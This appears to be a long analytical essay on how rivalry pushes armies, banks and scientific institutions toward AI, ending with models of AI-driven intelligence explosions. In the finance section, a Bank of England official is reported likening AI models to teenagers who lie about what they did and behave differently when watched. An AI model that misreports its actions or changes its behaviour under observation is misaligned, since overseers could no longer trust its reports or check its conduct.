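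In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an AI error nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship, according to four anonymous sources who spoke to CNN. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) first reported the incident on 18 September. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions.

*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. The analyst then used AI again to turn this into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were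 getting ready to board the ship when officials looked at the underlying intelligence and found the mistake. CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying.

The analyst, who should have been the first check, did not notice the error, though comparing the chatbot's conclusion with the manifest data might have been enough to stop the report. Readers tend to question a hurried note with gaps in it, but the second use of AI had given this claim the format of an ordinary intelligence product. Commanders treated it as accurate, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. They apparently didn't know that AI had written it, since officials discovered this only when they examined the report just before the operation.

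A single standard for verifying AI output might have made up for these failures, but CNN's sources said the military had none. They said that different parts of the military used different tools and safety procedures, and that comparable errors had happened before.

An old check caught the error when people other than the report's author went back to the evidence before forces acted. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits the analyst with finding the error, but the CNN text reprinted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) credits officials who reviewed the analyst's report. In that account, the correction depended on a second group of people having both the time and a reason to look. A boarding takes hours to prepare, and a confrontation with China is serious enough to make officials careful.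 Before a missile strike on a less sensitive target, officials might have had neither the time nor the same reason to check.

One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war". It may have, but a similar case in 1993 ended without fighting. American intelligence claimed that a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The US Navy followed it for weeks until inspectors in Saudi Arabia searched the ship and found no such ingredients. China was furious, and the episode did lasting damage to trust. No chatbot was involved, so this kind of mistake doesn't require AI. But in 2026, AI let one analyst quickly produce a polished, convincing false report without a colleague handling it.

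The evidence that competition played a part is indirect. Officials justify the rapid adoption of AI by saying that the United States must not fall behind in case it one day has to fight China, and Hegseth had told the whole department in January to experiment and remove barriers. That strategy made it more likely that an analyst would trust a chatbot too much. But nobody has reported that this analyst was thinking about China's AI, or that anyone skipped a check to keep up with a rival. The war with Iran is a more obvious source of time pressure. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a government system or a commercial product. If it was an ordinary commercial one, the January strategy may have played no part.

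The incident is better evidence of how a security dilemma could turn into a fight. If the boarding had gone ahead, Beijing would have seen armed Americans seize a Chinese ship on a false charge and had to guess whether it was an error or a pretext. Feng (2026), in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, quotes Shen Yi of Fudan University in Shanghai, who wants the two countries to set up ways to stop technical failures from becoming security crises. Shen says they could do this without sharing algorithms, military models or sensitive data. The article appeared in the *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper with an interest in embarrassing the Pentagon, but the proposal is sensible and would require very little of either side.

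### The talks in Geneva

International rules could weaken the dilemma by assuring each side that the other has accepted the same limits. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) reports that governments at a United Nations arms conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to begin drafting rules on autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to produce a text, but governments did not decide whether the rules would be binding. The United States had wanted a five-year process leading to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules.

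The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus, so any one government can block a strong text. Even a treaty would be difficult to verify. Inspectors can count missile launchers, but a drone that waits for a person's approval may look exactly like one that doesn't, and a software update can remove the approval step overnight. Each side would still have to guess what the other's systems can do.

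Such rules might not have applied to the Chinese ship either. Talks on autonomous weapons mainly concern machines that select and attack targets without further human action. In the ship incident, a person asked the question and sent the report, and officers prepared the boarding. Governments could agree on a binding treaty in 2028 that covers neither chatbots in intelligence offices nor systems like Maven that help officers choose targets.

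## Banks and markets: what a race for speed and accuracy does to finance

Economists have measured the race for speed among trading firms far more closely than any race between armies or AI developers, because exchanges record every order to the millionth of a second, while armies have to guess how fast their rivals are.

### How being first earns money

Suppose a dealer is offering 1,000 shares in a London company at £10.00 when a price in Chicago jumps. Everyone who follows both markets can see that the shares are now worth £10.01. The dealer sends a message cancelling the offer, and other firms send orders to buy at the old price. The exchange handles messages one at a time, in order of arrival. If a buyer's message arrives first, the buyer gains £10 at the dealer's expense, despite having no more information than the dealer or the other firms. Economists call this latency arbitrage, latency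 meaning delay.

Ordinary market records don't show these races, because an order that arrives too late leaves no trace in them. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, instead used the London Stock Exchange's full message traffic, 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days in 2015, which includes the notices telling firms that they were too late. They counted a race whenever at least two participants went for the same share at the same price, at least one succeeded and at least one failed. The messages also had to arrive so close together that the second sender could not have been reacting to the first.

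The average share in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest companies on the exchange, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. In about 4% of races the later message won, because random delays inside the exchange's computers were larger than the gap between the firms. All the races in one share took up 0.043 seconds of the trading day but accounted for 22% of the trading by value. Six firms won 82% of the races.

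The average race was worth only about £2. But dealers who expect to lose these races protect themselves by charging everyone slightly more to trade, and Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending latency arbitrage would cut this cost by 17%. They estimate that the races are worth about £60 million a year in total in Britain and around $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide. The global figure is a large extrapolation from nine weeks of data on one exchange, and their own range runs from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. They accept that ordinary savers need not worry about latency arbitrage.

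### Why the spending is rational and mostly wasted

Suppose two equally fast firms split prizes worth £10 million a year, and either can rent a faster link for £3 million. If only one firm rents it, that firm wins every race and keeps £7 million instead of £5 million. If its rival already has the link, renting one too leaves the firm with £2 million instead of nothing. Renting is better in both cases, so both firms rent. They are still equally fast, but each now keeps £2 million instead of the £5 million it would have kept if neither had rented.

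The race for trading speed is a prisoner's dilemma, as *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out, and investors bear the cost through worse prices. According to *Minimalist Market Design* (2024), more competition among fast traders did not remove the profits and "only raised the speed threshold for capturing them". The 2013 race model assumes that the slightest lead wins outright, which is very nearly true in high-speed trading.

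The earlier stages of the race did some good, because computerised trading narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices and made prices more informative. But it's hard to see who besides the winner gains when news from Chicago reaches London prices ten millionths of a second sooner.

In 2015 Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed a solution called frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then process them together at one price. A firm that was 10 millionths of a second ahead would benefit only if the interval ended within that gap, about one time in 10,000. If several firms wanted the dealer's old offer, they would have to outbid each other, which would push the price towards £10.01 and return most of the penny to the dealer.

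Major exchanges had not adopted the idea by 2024, although some had tried related ones. Aquilina and colleagues note that the firms earning billions have good reason to defend the present system. Exchanges also sell the fast data feeds and the space beside their own machines that racing firms need. Still, an exchange or its regulator could put the remedy in place by changing a rule that binds every competitor at once, whereas AI developers have no rule-maker of that kind.

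### Two failures at machine speed

On 6 May 2010 American share prices fell by several per cent within minutes and recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. According to the official account, which some economists dispute, the trouble began when one investment firm used a program to sell $4.1 billion of stock-index futures. The program sold in proportion to trading volume, regardless of price. Fast traders bought the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. Many automated traders then withdrew, and a few shares sold for a cent. An automatic five-second pause on the futures exchange stopped the fall there.

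This "flash crash" led American regulators to introduce circuit breakers for individual shares. If a share moved 10% within five minutes, trading in it paused for five minutes so that people could find out what was happening.

Two years later, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. A technician had failed to copy new software to one of eight servers, and obsolete code on that server began sending unintended orders. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, the firm's staff made things worse by removing the new software from the seven working servers, which then developed the same fault. Circuit breakers pause trading when prices swing suddenly, but they don't stop a firm from ruining itself at fairly normal prices. They were little help to Knight because most of the 154 stocks involved moved by less than 10%.

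Both failures involved simple programs, not what people would now call advanced AI. The programs' speed alone was enough to prevent their owners from keeping up.

### What banks have handed to AI

The best recent figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey that the central bank carried out with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 86% of the 196 firms that responded use AI, up from 75% in 2024, though the two groups of firms aren't strictly comparable. Of the 105 that answered the full questionnaire, 80% had deployed AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks in several steps. Firms could report more than one kind:

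| What the agents may do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support a person's decision | 80% |
| Act within fixed rules | 46% |
| Act, with human approval for some actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little live supervision | 2% |

Two per cent of the 105 firms is about two. The most common agents help with office work and programming. No more than 9% of firms expected to use agents within a year to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers.

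JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* report. This presumably refers to agents built on general models, since simple, narrow algorithms with well-defined tasks have placed orders without human approval for decades. No human could approve a trade in a race that lasts a few millionths of a second. Finance has mostly kept human review for systems that are more capable and harder to predict.

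Banks have been less cautious about depending on outsiders. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports from the same survey that outside suppliers now provide more than half of the AI systems firms consider most important, up from 35% in 2024. Only 24% of firms said they had deep knowledge of the systems they bought, compared with 77% for those they built, and 81% relied on the supplier's assurances and contracts.

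Financial firms rely on a small number of technology suppliers. The three largest cloud and computing providers account for 79% of the relationships that firms reported. For AI models, the Bank of England's 2024 edition of *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* put the share of the top three at 44%. The British Treasury has placed Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle under direct oversight because so many financial firms depend on them. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is on the list. The oversight covers resilience, so it is meant to deal with suppliers breaking down. It would do less about a model that kept running but gave many banks the same bad advice.

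### Mythos and the banks' software

One pressing reason for banks to want the strongest general model available is cybersecurity, which has little to do with trading. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve (the US central bank) and the Treasury called in the heads of the largest American banks to warn them about the ability of Anthropic's Mythos to find software flaws. *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic had given selected banks and other institutions early access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could look for weaknesses in their own systems and start repairing them before criminals had a comparable tool.

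The Federal Reserve itself had no access to the model for at least three months after the meeting, while its supervisors were telling banks to prepare for it.

Other supervisors acted at about the same time. Canada's banking regulator named Mythos in an April email to bank technology chiefs, which later became public under access-to-information rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Canada's banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks*). In May the European Central Bank told banks to repair flaws faster, while American regulators set no formal expectations (Pape, 2026, *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock*). Most supervisors know less about the technology than the firms they supervise. *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns* (Reuters, 2026) cites a Cambridge survey in which two in ten authorities reported advanced use of AI and only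 24% collected data on the industry's adoption of it.

Banks have the same reason as the National Security Agency to want the best model. Suppose a bank's model finds 95 of 100 serious flaws and a thief's finds 97. The thief may need only one flaw that the bank missed. Each stronger model therefore makes the previous one a weaker defence, and a developer that releases one creates some of the danger that it then helps its customers defend against. The resulting demand for frontier capability could continue for as long as models improve.

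The pressure on banks to use a model to look for flaws differs from competitive pressure in two ways. First, the bank's opponent is a criminal or a hostile state, so banks would want the model even if they didn't compete with one another. Second, looking for flaws does not require giving the model authority over money. Staff can read each repair before they install it, though supervisors who demand faster repairs leave them less time to do so.

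### Algorithms that learn to collude

Firms that use similar systems may also start to behave alike. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market in which several traders are programs with better information about an asset's value than the rest of the market. Each program learns by trial and error, repeating the trades that have paid well.

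If a share trading at £10 is really worth £11, informed traders who know this can profit by buying it, but their buying pushes the price towards £11 and shrinks the remaining profit. As a group, they would earn most if everybody bought a little. But each could earn more by buying a lot while the rest held back, so in a competitive market they all buy a lot.

The programs learned to limit their trading and earned more than competition would have allowed, although nobody had told them to cooperate and they could not communicate. Dou and colleagues trace this to two mechanisms. In calm markets, the programs learn to treat an unexpected price move as a sign that someone has traded too heavily, and they respond by trading heavily themselves for a while. The prospect of this punishment deters each program from trading too heavily.

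The other mechanism needs no such strategy and works in noisy markets too. A large trade is riskier than a small one, so it sometimes goes badly through bad luck. After a bad result, a program tends to stop trying that trade and never learns that it pays well on average. If every program learns in the same flawed way, they all avoid large trades, and none competes the extra profit away. A single firm with a better learning method could probably break this pattern, so firms have a reason to want better systems. The pattern is also a reason to worry when many firms use the same system.

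Brown (2025) objects in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* that collusion means a secret agreement, and that the Wharton paper itself rules out any agreement or intent. This is a fair point about language, but it makes the finding more awkward for regulators, because other investors pay for the timid trading either way, and laws against price-fixing generally require an agreement. A more serious reason to doubt the finding is that the simulated programs were simple and faced the same few opponents for a very long time, whereas a real market with easy profits available would attract newcomers.

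### Selling at the same moment

Regulators seem more worried about agents that all sell at once. One fund's agent selling on a piece of news barely moves the price, but if hundreds of agents built on the same two or three models react the same way, the price falls, which gives them a new reason to sell. *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, gave this warning in June. She also compared AI models to teenagers who lie about what they have done and behave differently when someone is watching, according to *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤* in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, warned in November that trading agents could collude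 and could also threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers.

The Bank, its German counterpart and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, are studying whether agents do herd in this way and whether circuit breakers or "kill switches" could contain them. Circuit breakers suit the problem because herding shows up in prices. A switch that turned off the agents themselves would be riskier, because part of the damage in 2010 came from automated traders leaving the market, and a regulator who switched off all the agents in a crisis would force the same kind of withdrawal.

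All of this is still a forecast, because only about two firms in the survey run broadly autonomous agents of any kind, which is too few to observe much herding.

### Rules that slow deployment, and pressure to loosen them

Finance has stronger checks on haste than most industries. British supervisors expect larger banks to keep a list of the models they use, have people who did not build a model test it before it goes live, and keep checking it afterwards. Auditors can ask to see the evidence. A regulated firm also remains responsible for what the systems it buys from suppliers do. A firm that makes a bad mistake is usually the first to lose money, and it loses it quickly, as Knight did. A bank that lets an untested agent move money is risking its own, which gives it more reason for caution than the developers in the race models, who cut precautions partly because a disaster would fall on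 everyone.

According to the Bank of England's *Summary of AI Roundtables* (2026), which followed meetings with firms in late 2025, cautious risk departments and traditional methods of testing models were holding up AI projects. Those methods suit a formula for predicting loan defaults, which the bank can inspect and which gives the same answer for the same inputs. They work poorly for a rented language model, because the bank can't inspect it and the supplier may replace it within months. In the 2026 survey, 54% of firms had trouble applying model-risk rules to suppliers' models.

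Firms could respond to that difficulty by waiting or by checking less, and there are signs of both. The low level of autonomy suggests that they are waiting. Many of the checks may also exist mainly in written policies. In the full survey, 94% of firms had policies on AI, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring, and similar shares reported periodic reviews or tests for data leaks.

The regulators also support responsible adoption of AI. The Bank's summary discusses ways to speed it up, such as minimum standards for AI suppliers. The FCA helps firms try out new systems through AI Live Testing and the Supercharged Sandbox, two schemes it describes in *AI in financial services* (2026). A firm's own checks cannot detect a danger that arises only from the interaction between firms. A bank can test its trading agent thoroughly, find that it sells sensibly on bad news, and have no way of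 knowing that forty other banks have just approved agents that will sell at the same moment.

On present evidence, banks are buying AI quickly but have been slow to give it authority. The fourth link in the argument, that institutions hand over decisions to keep up with rivals, does not yet hold for general AI in finance. It held for narrow trading programs twenty years ago, because nobody could compete on speed with a person involved in each trade.

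### Whether trading profit calls for superintelligence

Greater intelligence doesn't help a firm win the race for speed. Firms move their trading rules out of software and into specialised hardware to save time, and every extra calculation adds delay. A large language model takes a noticeable fraction of a second to answer, which is far too slow to compete. If trading were only latency arbitrage, the industry would spend its money on microwave links and have no interest in frontier AI.

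In trading over hours or months, the money goes to whoever best judges what something is worth. Robert Mercer, who used to help run the hedge fund Renaissance Technologies, once said that the firm was right 50.75% of the time and that this was enough to make billions. On equal bets at even odds, being right 50.75% of the time earns £1.50 for every £100 staked. Raising that to 51.5%, which takes less than one extra correct guess in a hundred, would double the profit to £3, so a fund should be willing to pay a great deal for a slightly better model.

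The advantage also disappears once rivals have the same model, because their trades move prices to the levels the model predicts. A fund that wants to keep its profits then needs a better model. This cycle has no obvious end, and in that sense the race for accuracy does create open-ended demand for smarter systems.

Two things weaken the demand. First, trading on good information moves the price, as in the simulated market of Dou and colleagues, so even perfect foresight earns a limited amount from any one share. Second, a frontier developer normally sells the same model to everyone. A fund gains little from a tool that all its competitors can rent, and has more reason to spend on private data and narrow models that nobody else can use. Banks that lend to AI companies also have an interest in the technology that doesn't depend on using it themselves.

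In one well-known case, trading money did help create a frontier developer. The Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer bought thousands of advanced chips for its own trading models, and in 2023 its co-founder Liang Wenfeng set up DeepSeek, which became one of China's leading AI companies. Liang said the aim was AGI and did not present the project as a way to trade better. High-Flyer had made its money with narrow systems and did not need AGI for its trading, but it supplied DeepSeek with cash, chips and experienced engineers.

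## Scientific institutions: competition for discoveries, and AI that improves AI

Scientists compete for credit at least as much as for money, and most of the credit for a discovery goes to whoever publishes it first. The American sociologist Robert Merton argued in *Priorities in Scientific Discovery* (1957) that this is why scientists have fought bitterly over who was first, as Newton and Leibniz did over calculus. Credit also brings jobs, grants and prizes. Rewarding whoever publishes first gives scientists a reason to publish what they find, but it also turns any question that two groups are working on into a race.

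### What it costs to come second

In *Scooped!* (2025), Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein measured what happens to scientists who lose a race for a discovery in structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and similar molecules. Researchers in that field deposit finished structures in a shared database, which shows when two teams had worked on the same one. Teams that came second were 2.5% less likely to publish and 18% less likely to get into a top-ten journal, and they received about 20% fewer citations. These losses are modest, but the biologists whom Hill and Stein surveyed thought they were larger, and people race because of the losses they expect.

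Hill and Stein also found, in *Race to the Bottom* (2025), that the most promising protein structures attracted the most competition, were completed fastest and were less accurate. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first. These findings are evidence from real work for Armstrong and colleagues' assumption that racing makes people trade care for speed. The stakes are much lower than in AI, though, because a later team can correct a poor protein structure.

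Suppose two laboratories are each a year away from explaining how the same enzyme works. One starts using a model that reads the literature, writes the analysis software and suggests experiments, which saves three months. The other can get a similar model or expect to come second. Unlike an army, it can also avoid the race by studying a different enzyme. The pressure to adopt AI should therefore be strongest where many groups want the same result.

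Scientific institutions would also have reasons to adopt AI even without competitors. Anthropic (2026) announced in February that two large American research organisations, the Allen Institute and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, would use Claude because laboratories now produce data faster than people can interpret it.

### AI use and scientific careers

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) is the largest study of what AI does for scientists. The researchers used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million papers relied on AI. On papers that experts had labelled, the model scored 0.875 out of 1 on a measure that counts both missed papers and false alarms. According to Physics World, the papers date from 1980 to 2025 and cover physics, biology, chemistry, geology, materials science and medicine.

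Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't, received 4.85 times as many citations and became research leaders 1.4 years earlier, according to the University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*.

AI may not have caused these differences. A well-funded group with twenty students publishes more than a professor working alone, and is also more likely to include somebody who can program. Ambitious scientists may also try new methods sooner. And scientists who publish more have more chances to be counted as AI users. Suppose that AI does nothing for anyone's output, that each paper has a 5% chance of using it, and that one such paper makes its author count as a user. Someone with 3 papers then has a 14% chance of being counted, and someone with 60 has a 95% chance, so users would seem far more productive than non-users.

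The study also provides little evidence about chatbots. Its definition of AI goes back to early machine learning, as Zhao (2026) points out in *AI has supercharged scientists—but may have shrunk science*, so many of the papers must have used narrow tools whose use did not fund frontier models. But a young scientist who sees that AI users get ahead has a reason to use AI too, even if AI didn't cause their success.

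Across science as a whole, AI use was associated with a 4.63% fall in the range of topics scientists studied and a 22% fall in their engagement with one another's work. Chemistry World's *AI research tools benefit individual scientists but may slow scientific progress* describes a drift towards the areas richest in data. If scientists crowd into the same topics, more of them will be competing for the same discoveries.

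AI can also broaden research. AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins, including many whose shapes nobody had worked out by experiment. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) found that basic research on those proteins rose by 15 to 40% relative to proteins with known structures, but found no similar shift in early drug development. This comparison is better evidence of cause than the career study, because AlphaFold provided much more new information about the first group of proteins than about the second. AI probably narrows research when it needs data that only popular fields have, and broadens it when it supplies the missing data.

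### National programmes

Governments also fear coming second. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. In the order, he described a race for global technology dominance and called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The Department of Energy, which runs 17 national laboratories, must connect their supercomputers and scientific data into one platform, train scientific AI models on it, and build agents that test hypotheses. The mission's stated aim is to double the productivity of American research within a decade.

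The department announced about $320 million of early funding in December 2025 and agreements with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. Nvidia and Oracle had already agreed to build a machine with 100,000 of Nvidia's processors at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago.

China's nearest equivalent is part of a wider plan, the "AI Plus" guidelines that the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in August 2025. The guidelines put science first among the six areas that AI should transform. They call for scientific AI models and better shared research facilities, but set no overall budget. They mostly cite economic development as the reason, while Trump's order cites rivalry. The *South China Morning Post* reported in December 2025 that China had connected an AI research agent to its national supercomputing network and opened it to more than a thousand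 institutions.

These programmes seem to provide little money for superintelligence. Much of the spending goes on specialised models, data and equipment that scientists would want anyway. The Genesis Mission probably matters more to frontier developers as an endorsement and a way into the national laboratories than as a source of revenue.

### The mathematics of 2026

Pure mathematics shows most clearly why a scientist might now need the strongest general model. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, published in December 2026 by the LessWrong user djbinder, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. Mathematicians had resolved fewer than that from 1992 to 2025, with no more than four in any year.

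Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. From this, djbinder found no support for the theory that AI mainly finds counterexamples, which can sometimes be found just by searching through many cases.

The most famous result was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with Claude and released it on 20 November, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. After several independent checks, the Lean community certified it as correct the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The neuroscientist and journalist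 Requarth, in *AI won't fix a broken system*, repeats a comparison between speeding up science with AI and adding lanes to a road when a tollbooth is causing the delay. Machine-checked mathematics has hardly any such delays, while most sciences have to wait for physical work such as growing cells or making telescope observations.

A proof is also all or nothing, so a model that gets nine-tenths of the way may earn its user no credit. As with software flaws, a slightly weaker model can therefore be worth much less. But in some of the most famous cases, the winners were the AI developers. In October both OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard certain logic problems are for computers. OpenAI released its work on 26 October, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). In *A 2^o(n)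 Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), Anthropic dated its core algorithm to 16 October, a traditional move in a priority dispute, and credited an internal model that had worked with no human input. University mathematicians can't easily compete in such a race, because developers have stronger models than the ones they sell.

### A supplier that competes with its customers

A dispute in biology raised the same difficulty more sharply. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced a discovery that Claude had made with "only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

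Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) describes how about 950 Claude agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours. They gathered more than 200,000 enzymes of a type that writes DNA from RNA, narrowed these to 3,500 candidate systems, and wrote reports on 20. One system, found in viruses that infect bacteria, combined such an enzyme with a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats, which resemble part of CRISPR. Human scientists then showed in the laboratory that infection produces short RNA copies of the repeats. Nobody knows what the system does, and there is no evidence that it edits genes.

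Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said he already knew about the enzyme system that Claude had reportedly discovered. According to Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog, yapay zekayı eğittiğinden* (2026), his team had studied the system for four years without publishing and had regularly used Anthropic's models for the last three. Mestre kept drafts and analyses in a private Claude account. He told CNN that the announced discovery was "essentially the same finding", according to Hunt's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026).

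Mestre does not allege deliberate copying. He thinks it likelier that people guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. This has some support, since four of the six people who wrote Anthropic's paper are senior molecular biologists. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published description, that it does not train Claude on what users type, and that its biology team can't see those records. Everyone may be telling the truth, because independent discovery is common in science. Outsiders can't compare the two findings as long as Mestre's work stays unpublished.

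Anthropic published first, so by the usual rule it gets the credit. A group that withholds a result for four years has always risked losing credit for it, but the risk grows when a competitor can search the same data in 21 hours. That should push scientists to publish sooner and to use stronger models themselves.

Competition for discoveries could also push scientific institutions away from frontier developers. R&D World reports that Anthropic sells Claude Science, a product for researchers, to drug companies while running its own discovery programme. Its customers may have to share unpublished ideas with a company that could beat them to the result. *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le ha robado sus* (Martínez Ron, 2026) reports that Mestre has said he will stop using Claude and recommends that others look for alternatives. A laboratory with enough hardware could run an open-weight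 model on its own machines, though the model would be some months behind the frontier.

### When the science is AI research

AI research is a science that produces models which can do the work of building the next ones. Better AI can help an army fight or a bank trade, but it doesn't make either one an AI developer. A frontier developer can use its own models to build better ones, so it would still want to improve them if every army, bank and university stopped buying.

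Good's intelligence explosion is the extreme case of this process, in which each system builds a better successor. The idea is now discussed well beyond philosophy. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has co-authors from directly competing companies, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

The philosopher Toby Ord explains the usual mathematical model. In it, Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, lets A stand for how efficiently AI software uses compute, so that doubling A gets twice as much AI work out of the same computers. L is the amount of research labour. Then

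growth of A = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β).

The constant δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.8, doubling the number of researchers raises their output by only 74%. The exponent β, which is above 0, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, the percentage growth rate keeps falling, because each improvement takes more work than the last.

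Now suppose that AI can do the research as well as people can, on a fixed stock of computers, C. More efficient software runs more AI researchers on the same machines, so L = C × A, and the equation becomes

growth of A = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β).

Everything now depends on whether λ is larger than β. If it is, the final exponent is above 1 and each doubling of A takes less time than the one before. If β is larger, each doubling takes longer. With λ at 0.8 and a first doubling that takes 12 months, the equation gives these results:

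| β | Months for each of the first five doublings | Total months for a 32-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 12, 9, 7, 5, 4 | 37 |
| 0.8 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 60 |
| 1.2 | 12, 16, 21, 28, 36 | 113 |

In the top row, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into about 50 months. Nobody expects infinite efficiency, so the equation must stop being accurate before then.

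Nobody knows the true values well enough to say which row applies. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), used values of λ divided by β from 0.4 to 3.6. Any value above 1 means acceleration, so their range covers both outcomes. The model also assumes that AI researchers grow in number but never get cleverer, so Ord regards it as something of a lower bound.

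### How well AI does AI research

The equation assumes that AI can replace researchers completely. Two tests from late 2026 give different impressions of how close that is.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model chose the experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the model drew the conclusions. It used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each problem among 24 recruited experts. By the paper's measure, the efficiency of AI models had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

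Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. It reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that no model met the standard it expects of employees on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Epoch AI found that on research tasks the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

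The results are compatible because Jaffe and Sherburn tested how well a model chooses experiments once somebody has set the problem, while Epoch AI's tasks also required judgement about which findings mattered. A model that favours its own weaker work would judge a research programme poorly. If people still have to do a tenth of the work at their old speed, the whole process can become at most ten times faster, however quickly AI does the rest.

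The speed of progress also provides evidence. OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that this loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to compute and data, would have suggested a slowdown. An intelligence explosion might begin this way, but the figures come from one company, the fast period is less than a year long, and the data don't separate the effect of research by AI from that of extra compute or human ideas.

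A shortage of compute could also prevent an intelligence explosion, because researchers need computers to run experiments, and a million AI researchers waiting for the same machines won't achieve much. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) lists this among the main criticisms of the explosion argument and cites work by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu. Using data from four leading AI companies, Whitfill and Wu (2025) found that extra researchers could readily make up for scarce compute in one version of their model, but hardly at all in a version that accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments. The *TasteVal* result gives some support to the explosion argument, since a model that chooses experiments well needs fewer of them, but compute would still be a limit if the experiments that matter keep getting bigger.

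### Thorstad's objections

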